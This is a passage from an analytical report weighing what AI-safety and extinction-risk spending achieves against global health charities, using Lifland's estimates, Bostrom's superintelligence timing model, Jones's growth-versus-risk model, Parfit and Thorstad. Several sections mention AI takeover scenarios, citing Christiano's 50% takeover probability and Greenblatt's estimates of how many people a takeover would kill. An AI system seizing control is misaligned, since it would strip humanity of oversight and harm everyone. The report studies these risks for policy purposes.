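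The other rows are no more reliable. For pandemics, the paper he used implied $104,167 per life. Because the paper described its estimate as conservative, he cut the figure about a hundredfold. For nuclear war, he assumed a 40% chance over the century, 5 billion deaths, and a cost of $25 billion to remove 1% of the risk. He described that as the same rate as for pandemics, but his final pandemic figure implies only $2.4 billion. At that price, preventing nuclear war would cost $120 per life, the lowest cost in the table (own calculation), even though most people's descendants would recover from the war. As one commenter pointed out, the first row comes from a proposal about how much funders should be willing to pay, not from an estimate of results.

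AI safety looks 12 times as cost-effective as global health in this table, but Lifland considered the causes roughly equal because he thought many of the figures could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. He used the table to argue against giving AI priority. Anyone who wants to give extinction risks *strong* priority over global health therefore needs either better evidence about what the money achieves or another reason, such as concern for future people. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds much of both fields, also thought that an advantage of 4 to 20 times was no "slam dunk."

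Lifland was also suspicious of the idea that people who care greatly about future generations and people who don't care about them at all should be told to work on the same thing. Lewis had said something similar. One reply was that this is less surprising than it looks, because global health charities needed strong evidence behind them, while people working on extinction were willing to consider strange and unproven ideas and so might have found cheaper ways to save lives.

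### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander calculated in his original post that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which charities could save for $30 million. He thought that spending $30 million on reducing the risk would probably lower it by much more than one in a million. Lifland answered that this was far from obvious. At the same rate, a reduction of 1 in 10,000 is worth $3 billion. That is only three times the most that the funding proposal in his table would pay, and an estimate could easily be off by a factor of three.

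Alexander replied that the exercise was too academic to guide anyone. He argued that ordinary people who want to stay alive won't consult a table first, and that a perfect philosopher would have a dozen other awkward questions to settle, such as whether ending all animal suffering makes extinction less bad. He said his own concern came from thinking that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths."

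That answer is honest, but it gives up the claim that current lives are enough. Lifland responded that advocates should tell people this, especially people they hope will spend a career on the problem. Alexander's argument about ordinary motives is stronger. Most people put their own families ahead of strangers, and for them a malaria net in Nigeria isn't a substitute for their own children's safety. The comparison with charities is persuasive only to someone who values everyone now alive equally.

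### What the next dollar buys

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but he expected tens or even hundreds of billions to follow over the next few decades. A new donation adds to the end of that total, where the returns are probably 10 to 100 times lower. That would raise Lifland's $375 per life to between $3,750 and $37,500 (own calculation), so someone who counts only current lives could easily prefer to fund malaria nets.

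Lifland wasn't sure that AI safety work had started with the easiest gains, because nobody yet knew which research would work. His best guess was that each doubling of spending adds about the same amount of safety. In that case, when spending is ten times as high, the next dollar is a tenth as effective.

Spending has grown a lot since then. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the field, and that the total would soon pass $1 billion. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the head of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has now gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80%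 of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new funding for years.

There is still no good estimate of what money spent on AI safety achieves. In a 2025 forum discussion, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a participant knew of only one attempt to model its cost-effectiveness, from 2021. Anyone trying again would have to make up several inputs, and changing them would radically change the result, but the participant still thought more people should try.

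Returns diminish in global health as well. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) gives the example of a charity that first sends mosquito nets to the areas with the most malaria, at $5,000 per life saved, and then to areas with less, at $8,000. In 2025 GiveWell considered grants that were only half as cost-effective as its average grant, which suggests a marginal cost of around $10,000 per life saved (own calculation). Coefficient Giving has since committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) accepts that more funding makes the next grant less cost-effective, but expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund.

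A donor with $10 million can reasonably treat $5,000 as the price of saving a life, but a government could not spend hundreds of billions a year at that price. About 4.3 million children under five die each year in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Saving all of them for $5,000 each, which charities can't do, would cost $22 billion a year (own calculation). Jones's 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion.

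### Who is still alive when the danger comes

Another comment pointed out that Lifland's table overstates the benefit to current people. Lifland multiplied a risk spread over a century by everyone alive today, though many of them will be dead before the danger comes. Lewis avoided the problem by considering one year's spending and one year's risk, but he noted that the same investment ten years later would be worth less on a view that counts only people who exist now.

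If ages are spread evenly and everyone lives to 76, a catastrophe at a random time in the next century would, on average, take about a quarter as many years of life from people now alive as one today. The cost per year of life saved would therefore be about four times as high. If the danger falls within the next ten years, the cost is only about 15% higher than for a catastrophe today (own calculation).

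The same rule also lowers the value of the alternatives. Farmed chickens live for two years at most, so a campaign for better cages mainly helps birds that have not yet hatched. Nets mostly protect young children, and a program that takes years to set up will protect many who are not yet born. The risk of a catastrophe soon also makes nets less valuable, because a child saved from malaria may die in it. Someone who accepts Christiano's 50% probability and Greenblatt's average of 51% killed should value saving that child about a quarter less (own calculation).

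### Factors of two and factors of a thousand

The next table shows what the estimates imply if the catastrophe would kill everyone and if it would kill half of humanity (own calculation).

| Estimate | Cost per life if everyone dies | Cost per life if half die |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter on Lewis: AI, 10% risk | $125 | $250 |
| Lifland: AI | $375 | $750 |
| Lifland, with returns 10 times lower | $3,750 | $7,500 |
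| Lifland, with returns 100 times lower | $37,500 | $75,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, cautious inputs | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Lewis: mean | $300,000 | $600,000 |

The highest estimate in each column is 2,400 times the lowest, mainly because people disagree about the size of the risk and how much of it money can remove. Halving the death toll only doubles the cost per life saved. For a donor who could otherwise save a life for $5,000, that doubling changes the decision in one row, where Todd's more moderate discount brings the cost of saving a life through AI safety close to that of malaria nets.

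An American official who counts only Americans should multiply each cost by about 24 and compare it with $14.2 million. If everyone dies, every estimate is below that figure. If half die, all of them are still below it except Lewis's, which is about equal to it. On most of these estimates, it therefore matters far more whether the money comes from a safety budget or from a donor who could buy bed nets than whether the catastrophe kills everyone or only half of humanity.

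## When AI's benefits to living people are counted too

The estimates so far leave out AI's benefits, but anyone who counts the living people AI might kill should also count those it might save. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and aging, and advanced AI might find ways to prevent many of those deaths. That could be a reason to build AI faster, as William MacAskill feared. In 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out how strong that reason might be.

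### Paying for safety or waiting for it

A government can reduce AI risk by paying for safety research or by slowing AI down. Research costs money. Delay also leads to more deaths if AI-driven medicine would have saved people who die in the meantime. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.78% of humanity. The table shows how much a one-year delay must lower the probability of catastrophe to save as many lives as are lost by waiting (own calculation).

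| Fraction killed (*f*) | If AI would prevent every death | If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 points | 0.08 points |
| 0.5 | 1.6 points | 0.16 points |
| 0.1 | 7.8 points | 0.78 points |

A $10 billion research program passed the American test if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 117,000. A year's delay has to lower the risk by about 900 times as much if AI would otherwise prevent all deaths, and by 90 times as much if it would prevent a tenth of them. These thresholds are much closer to the total risk, so the fraction of people killed is more likely to change the decision about delay than the decision about research.

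If the pause Paul Christiano proposed lasted six months, and AI would otherwise have prevented every death in that time, about 31 million more people would die. Someone who accepts Christiano's 50% chance of takeover and Ryan Greenblatt's average estimate that takeover would kill 51% of people should still support the pause if it removes at least 1.5% of the risk. But someone who puts the risk at 0.3% should reject it even if it removed all of that risk and the catastrophe would kill everyone. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, that person should support a pause that removed at least 13% of the extinction risk (own calculation).

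The tax on AI chips that Charles Jones suggested would both pay for safety research and slow AI down. But safety research can also speed up AI's release, because a developer who thinks a system has become safer may release it sooner. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers should accept even more. He therefore warned that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

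### Forty years against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). This focus on living people is unexpected from him, since his earlier work helped found longtermism. He compares building superintelligence to surgery that could kill the patient but is meant to treat a disease that will be fatal without it.

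In his simplest model, people choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *p*, launching raises life expectancy if

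**(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40**

which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because each person loses 40 years if the launch fails but gains 1,360 if it succeeds. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. That is still far above the risks governments accept from other technologies, though those technologies don't extend everyone's remaining life by half.

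### How long to wait

Besides launching AI now or never, we could launch it later, after researchers have had time to make it safer. Bostrom assumes the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and looks for the launch date that gives people the longest lives on average.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. Four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting a year deprives about 2% of people of long lives. It also lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. These effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. With a higher starting risk, the same rate of progress removes more percentage points each year, so a longer wait is worthwhile.

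Bostrom then discounts future years at 3%, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and gives extra years less value the more years a person already has. The table shows the delays he calculates to be best when the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row adds one assumption to the row above.

| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
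| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterward is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favors waiting because most of the extra centuries are far in the future, while the danger of a failed launch is near. A better life after launch favors launching sooner, and diminishing value favors caution. In the last row, people who start with a 50% or 80% risk wait until it has fallen to about 21% and then launch.

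The rate of safety progress matters as much as the starting risk. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves little, and in the simplest version people should launch at once even when the risk is 50%. If it falls by 90% a year, they don't need to wait long. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow.

These delays are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people die while they wait. To give everyone an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying every year, regardless of age. The real death rate is 0.78% a year, about a third of that, because most people are young enough to be unlikely to die in the next decade. With realistic death rates, the best delay for a 20% risk in the first row rises from eight months to about ten years. In the third row, it rises from zero to about two years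 (own calculation).

Bostrom also expects safety research to go faster once researchers can study the finished system. In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, then by 25% over the next year, and more slowly later. On those assumptions, the remaining risk falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years after the system exists, compared with 41% over the five years before (own calculation).

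If the initial risk is 20% and the system is unavoidably five years away, the best plan is to pause for less than four months before deploying it. But if people could have the system immediately, they should take it and pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." They would then deploy it four years earlier than in the first case, with a risk of about 10% instead of 8% (own calculation).

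The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress happening, and Bostrom's rates for it are assumptions. It also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. A company with a clear lead could use it to take extra precautions, but Bostrom notes that any lead is now a few months at most. If the companies hurry and then can't pause, they will have given up years of safety work for nothing. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing them and to wait if it keeps failing.

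### If a failed launch leaves survivors

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of doom can also mean the expected fraction of people who die. The condition for launching then becomes

***p* × *f* < 97%**

Because *p* can't be more than 100%, this is always true if *f* is below 97%. Launching raises average life expectancy even if a catastrophe is certain, as long as just over 3% of people survive and enjoy the gains. For example, if AI killed 96% of humanity, 320 million people would survive. At 1,400 years each, they would have 448 billion years of life in total, more than the 320 billion that today's 8 billion people have left (own calculation). Bostrom accepts that on these assumptions even a 100% chance of launching a misaligned system could be tolerable, since it might not kill everyone, and he cites Greenblatt's notes on this.

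One objection is that survivors of a failed launch would probably not get the new medicine. If they lived out their 40 years without it, the highest acceptable probability of failure would be 97.1% if everyone died and 98.6% if half did (own calculation). The fraction killed then hardly matters, because in this model even extinction takes only 40 years from each person, while a successful launch could add 1,360.

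A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used the footnote to attack the whole approach. Almost everyone would find it monstrous to accept a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% very long lives. Yet that deal has the same life expectancy as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives very long. The commenter thought the gamble was even worse, because the deal would at least leave people to continue the human race.

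Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing people in a lottery might be worse than letting technology advance, even if the expected results were the same, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Those are good reasons to treat a risk that everyone shares differently from the sacrifice of most people for the rest, but a model that only adds up years of life can't distinguish the two.

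His other assumptions make the result less extreme. The next table shows the highest value of *p* × *f* at which launching now is better than never launching, if survivors enjoy the gains. All rows except the first and last are this report's own calculations.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable *p* × *f* |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counting equally | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, life afterward twice as good | 72% |
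| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 61% |
| Only 20 extra years, no discounting | 33% |

With the discount rate alone, AI's benefits to living people would not justify a catastrophe that was certain to kill half of humanity, but they would justify a 50% chance of one, since each person's risk of death would then be 25%.

The fraction killed also affects how long it is best to delay AI. If there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone and the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in Bostrom's simplest timing model is 9.4 years. If the same failure would kill half of all people, the best delay is 2.8 years, and if it would kill a tenth, it is best not to delay at all (own calculation). Conceding that many people would survive therefore weakens the case for delay much more than the case for safety research.

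### Growth, extinction and longer lives

Jones first asked whether to use dangerous AI at all, and later how much to spend on safety. His 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* addresses the first question by weighing faster economic growth against a risk of extinction. Houlden (2024) explains the model for non-economists in *'The AI Dilemma'*.

Society can switch on an AI that speeds up growth but adds a risk of extinction every year, and can switch it off again later. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones finds that they should keep the AI running until

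**value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk**

A year of life in the United States is now worth about six years of consumption, so the AI is worth switching on only if the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is more than about six. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the ratio is 10, so the AI is worth switching on. With a 2% risk, the ratio falls to 5, and society should never switch it on.

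How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, they should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction (own calculation from Jones's rule).

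In a second version, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and all the risk comes at the start. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk of death that one living person should accept for these benefits, given 2% growth without AI and a 1% discount rate (own calculation from Jones's setup).

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
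|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithm) | 36% | 59% | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |
| Faster | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| Faster still | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

In the last two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because money can make people only so much better off. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because it directly compensates people for the years of life they might lose. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on how much AI improves medicine, unless the benefit of extra money declines unusually slowly as people get richer.

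If a catastrophe would kill half of humanity and the survivors would still get the benefits, a 30% cut-off becomes 60%.

Houlden added economic growth without AI and a temporary pause, both of which Jones had left out. With 2% yearly growth without AI, the best length of time to run the AI fell in one case from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% did slightly more harm than good in most cases, but in the best case it raised the value of the future by 3.3%. Houlden later found an error in his search for the best length of pause. With the corrected code, pausing was worthwhile in cases where his original table had no pause.

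### Consent and what people want

A patient who has risky surgery chooses it, whereas a company that launches superintelligence makes the decision for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that nobody should launch it without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes a bit too far. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

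On the forum, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that studying the tradeoffs can inform a decision, whoever ought to make it. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it also means that a favorable result doesn't give anyone permission to launch.

The calculation also may not capture what people want. Häggström guesses, without citing a survey, that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's own assumption about diminishing value, which he takes from health economics, implies that a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the value of the life ahead of them (own calculation). But Bostrom says that few people would take such a bet at 50%, and it is hard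 to believe that many would take it at 40%.

People may also want humanity to continue after they die. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the forum version, thought that almost any politician would be horrified by a world where everyone became infertile but lived a happy life. He added that earlier generations who followed the reasoning in Bostrom's model would have bet everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction.

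Another commenter estimated how much a wish for humanity to survive would matter. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best delay of eight months gives people 1,120 years of life on average. If they would give up a tenth of those years to help humanity survive, they should wait about 11 years. They would still expect 1,008 years each, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6% (these two percentages are this report's calculations). Living people hold this wish, so an analyst can count it without giving weight to the interests of people not yet born. But it is a reason to wait longer only if the catastrophe would end humanity, because the wish would still come true if half of humanity survived and rebuilt.

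Häggström suspects that Bostrom's focus on existing people lets him disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations. Bostrom does say in the paper that he isn't supporting any particular policy there, and on the forum that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as developers moving to less careful countries or a temporary ban becoming permanent. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speed anyway. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract in February 2026 under the title *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, and the post included both the surgery comparison and the person-affecting assumption behind it.

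### Whether the medicine would come, and for whom

All of these results depend on AI extending the lives of the people it doesn't kill. Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of risk. With discounting, the exact number matters less, because years centuries away count for almost nothing.

Who gets the treatment matters more. The highest risk of extinction at which launching raises average life expectancy would fall from 97% to 77% if only one person in ten got the treatment, and to 25% if only one in a hundred did. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, which would justify a risk of about 1 in 78,000 (own calculation). Bostrom's paper considers how the best launch date differs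 between old and young or rich and poor, but leaves aside most questions about who would share in the benefits. Another commenter feared that the people in control of a successful AI might force everyone else into permanent servitude. Someone who thinks that likely should count it as worse than death, but no version of the model includes it.

Other critics objected that superintelligence may not be the only way to get these benefits. Narrower AI tools could speed up medical research without the same danger, and some commenters put their hopes in cryonics, which freezes people after death so that they might be revived later. One critic complained that Bostrom shows how his results would change if death rates fell before the launch but never estimates how likely that is. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He was less hopeful about getting it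 soon, because progress has been slow and treatments might be too expensive to reach most people.

He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research into aging, which he saw as another reason to pause late. If people already had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds when the system was ready, the best pause in one of his high-risk scenarios would last 18 years instead of six. Funding ordinary research into aging could therefore serve AI safety policy by making a long pause less harmful to the people living through it.

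## What is added by valuing future people

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and 99% dead, which is also the result if only current lives count. He believed the difference between 99% and 100% dead was "very much greater."

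His reason was that the future could be very long. The Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, civilization so far would fill a fraction of a second. A war that killed 99% of people might leave nearly all of that history still to come, whereas a war that killed everyone would end it.

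Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree, because they want the largest possible sum of happiness. He thought others would agree too, even if they see little value in that sum, as long as they care about science, art and progress toward a just world, because the highest achievements in all of these probably lie ahead.

### The formula with a future in it

Let *N* be the value of the lives of everyone now alive, and let *F* be the value, in the same units, of the future that extinction would destroy. Extinction costs *N* + *F*. Mass death costs *fN* straight away, and there is also a chance *q* that the survivors never recover, in which case the future is lost anyway. So

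**badness of extinction ÷ badness of mass death = (*N* + *F*) ÷ (*fN* + *qF*)**

The table gives this ratio for a disaster that kills half of humanity (own calculation).

| Value of the future (*F*) | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| *N* | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2*N* | 5.8 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10*N* | 18 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000*N* | 95 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
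| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If future people count for nothing, the ratio is 1/*f*, as before. The row for 2*N* corresponds to counting one future generation, which nearly doubled Jones's best budget. As *F* grows, people now alive make up less of either total, and the ratio approaches 1/*q*. With a 10% chance that survivors never recover, extinction can't be more than ten times as bad as the death of half of humanity, even if trillions of people would otherwise have lived. Longtermists who think extinction is thousands of times worse therefore assume that survivors would almost certainly recover.

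When *q* equals *f*, valuing future people doesn't change the ratio. When *q* is larger than *f*, it makes mass death closer to extinction in relative badness.

Parfit's claim also depends on how likely survivors are to recover. The step from peace to 99% dead loses 0.99*N* + *qF*, and the step from there to 100% loses 0.01*N* + (1 − *q*)*F*. If survivors are sure to recover, the last step is larger as long as the future is worth more than 98% as much as the lives of everyone now alive. If *q*, the chance that they fail to recover, is 25%, the future has to be worth at least about twice as much as those lives. If survivors are as likely to fail as to recover, Parfit's claim is false however much the future is worth (own calculation).

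The formula leaves out the people who would never be born while the survivors rebuilt. They are a tiny share of the people in a future lasting a million years, but could be a large share in one lasting a few centuries.

### Would the survivors recover?

Hardly anyone has studied whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that governments have little incentive to plan for a world in which their country probably no longer exists. The most detailed attempt is Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* She judged how likely each of three disasters was to cause extinction within about a generation if civilization collapsed.

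| Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, but worse | "Fairly unlikely" |

Survivors could live on stored food for a year or more while they learned to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. A nuclear winter would cool the Southern Hemisphere much less than the Northern. Rodriguez thinks 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the planet.

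Rodriguez's main argument is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 800,000 people live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 5,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, that chance rises to 45%, but Rodriguez considers 99% too pessimistic. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

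She calls this work a first step and spent only a few hours on some parts. The multiplication also assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others'. That is reasonable for droughts and local disease outbreaks, but it would be wrong for an AI system that was still running and could reach every group, or whose industry was heating the whole planet. Her estimates therefore fit a pandemic that someone made with AI's help much better than they fit an AI takeover.

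Humanity could also fail to recover without going extinct. Survivors might never rebuild an industrial economy, or might end up under a permanent tyranny, and Rodriguez left both possibilities for later work. People have already burned much of the easily reached coal and oil, which could make rebuilding harder, although survivors would inherit books, metal and improved crops. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times as likely as one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, which implies a *q* of about 2%.

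Survivors who rebuilt would eventually reach dangerous technology again. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the survivors faced the same risk after rebuilding, a 10% chance of never rebuilding would become a 25% chance of losing the future, and extinction would be at most four times as bad as mass death, rather than ten times (own calculation). The risk could be lower if the survivors were more careful.

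After an AI takeover, *q* could be close to 1, because the survivors would have to take back control from something much more capable than themselves. If a takeover that left survivors would kill 35% of people, as Greenblatt guesses, extinction is 2.9 times as bad as the takeover for someone who counts only current lives. For someone who values the future at 1,000*N* and gives humanity a 10% chance of regaining it, extinction is only 1.1 times as bad (own calculation). If takeover would ruin the future, a longtermist has little need to argue that it would also kill everyone.

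The concession weakens the longtermist case far more when the catastrophe is a pandemic. With *q* at 1% and *F* at 1,000*N*, replacing extinction with the death of half of humanity divides the longtermist benefit of prevention by 95, but only halves the benefit in current lives. Because the longtermist benefit was much larger to begin with, preventing that pandemic is still worth 10.5*N* to longtermists, which is 21 times its value in current lives (own calculation).

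### What the future counts for

The value of *F* depends on an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) works out what the main theories imply about extinction.

On the total view, every additional life worth living makes the world better by the amount of wellbeing in it, however many people there are already. *F* is then the wellbeing of everyone who would have lived, which could be enormous. The best-known objection is that, for any population of very happy people, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even if its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

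On person-affecting views, no one loses by never being born, so *F* is zero on the simplest of these views. Many people who like them also accept an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable person makes the world worse but creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Some philosophers object that the asymmetry would make extinction desirable, because a few future people would be miserable and the happiness of all the others would not count.

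Mogensen replies that this objection treats a bad thing plus a neutral thing as bad overall, which people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny. Suppose Ann is the only person and has a wellbeing of 5. Adding Ben, at 1, makes the world neither better nor worse. Moving both to 4 is then an improvement, because the total rises and they become equal. So the world with both at 4 can't be worse than the world with Ann alone at 5, which means that adding Ben, which was supposed to be neutral, has offset Ann's loss of a point.

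The same reasoning implies that adding people can cancel out gains. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore be unable to say that human survival is better than extinction, even if they think survival has other benefits.

Critical-level views subtract a threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding it to the total. If future people would have an average wellbeing of 10 and the threshold is 8, *F* is a fifth of its value on the total view. If they would average 7, new lives count as a loss on average, even though the people living them would be glad to be alive (own calculation).

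On the average view, future people add value only if their lives are better than the average of everyone who ever lives. Even an endless future can't raise that average above the future people's own level, so *F* has an upper limit. The average may also have to include animals. Mogensen notes that if most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, the average could be below zero, and adding people whose lives were bad, but slightly less bad than average, would then count as an improvement. Most philosophers who work on the subject find that conclusion extremely implausible.

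Someone unsure which moral theory is right could average *F* across theories. Suppose they give the total view a 1% chance of being right, and *F* is 1,000*N* on that view and zero otherwise. The average *F* is then 10*N*, which makes extinction about seven times as bad as the death of half of humanity if *q* is 10% (own calculation). Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to average moral theories in this way, because the theories may have no common unit.

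### How long the future would last

On the total view, *F* also depends on how many people will live. Bostrom described a billion people living at a time for a billion years as a conservative scenario. That is 10 million billion lives, so he concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred million lives.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the total view for the sake of argument but objects to how Bostrom uses it. To last a billion years, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in turn, so surviving one danger does not guarantee that future. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long would require a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. We can do something about the risk this century, but probably very little about the risk a million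 years from now.

An earlier paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), uses a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% per century and humanity survives this one, it can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. If the risk is 2%, it can expect fifty. Halving this century's risk saves half a century of human life on average in either case, because it adds a 10-percentage-point chance of five centuries or a 1-point chance of fifty.

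When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future we would save also has a lower expected value, and the two effects cancel. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century of human life. That undermines a common argument for longtermism, which combines a high estimate of the risk with a very large estimate of the future's value.

Thorstad's argument removes the astronomical numbers, but future people still account for most of the value lost in extinction. Eight billion people would live 800 billion years in a century, while those now alive have about 320 billion years left. At a 20% risk per century, extinction would destroy an expected five centuries, or 12.5 times the years left to people now alive. With *q* at 10%, extinction would be 7.6 times as bad as the death of half of humanity (own calculation).

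To restore the astronomical numbers, a longtermist can argue that the risk is high now but will soon be very low, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Ord thinks the current level of risk can't last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either bring it under control or be destroyed. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century (own calculation).

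| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

If the danger never passes, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. So the case for enormous value depends on the dangerous period being short and the later risk being tiny. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. I expect most people would find a permanent risk as low as 1 in 10,000 per century hard to believe, but even a small chance of it would greatly raise the cut's expected value. If there is a 1% chance that the danger falls to that level after two centuries, and a 99% chance that it never falls, the cut is worth 1.7 centuries (own calculation).

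These assumptions can change a spending decision. Thorstad considers a $250 billion biosecurity program that lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Its original analysts assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and in one of their models the program cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century and the program helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If only current lives count, and 10 billion people have 40 years left each, the program would cost between $3,100 and $12,500 per year of life saved (own calculation).

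### Whether the future would be good

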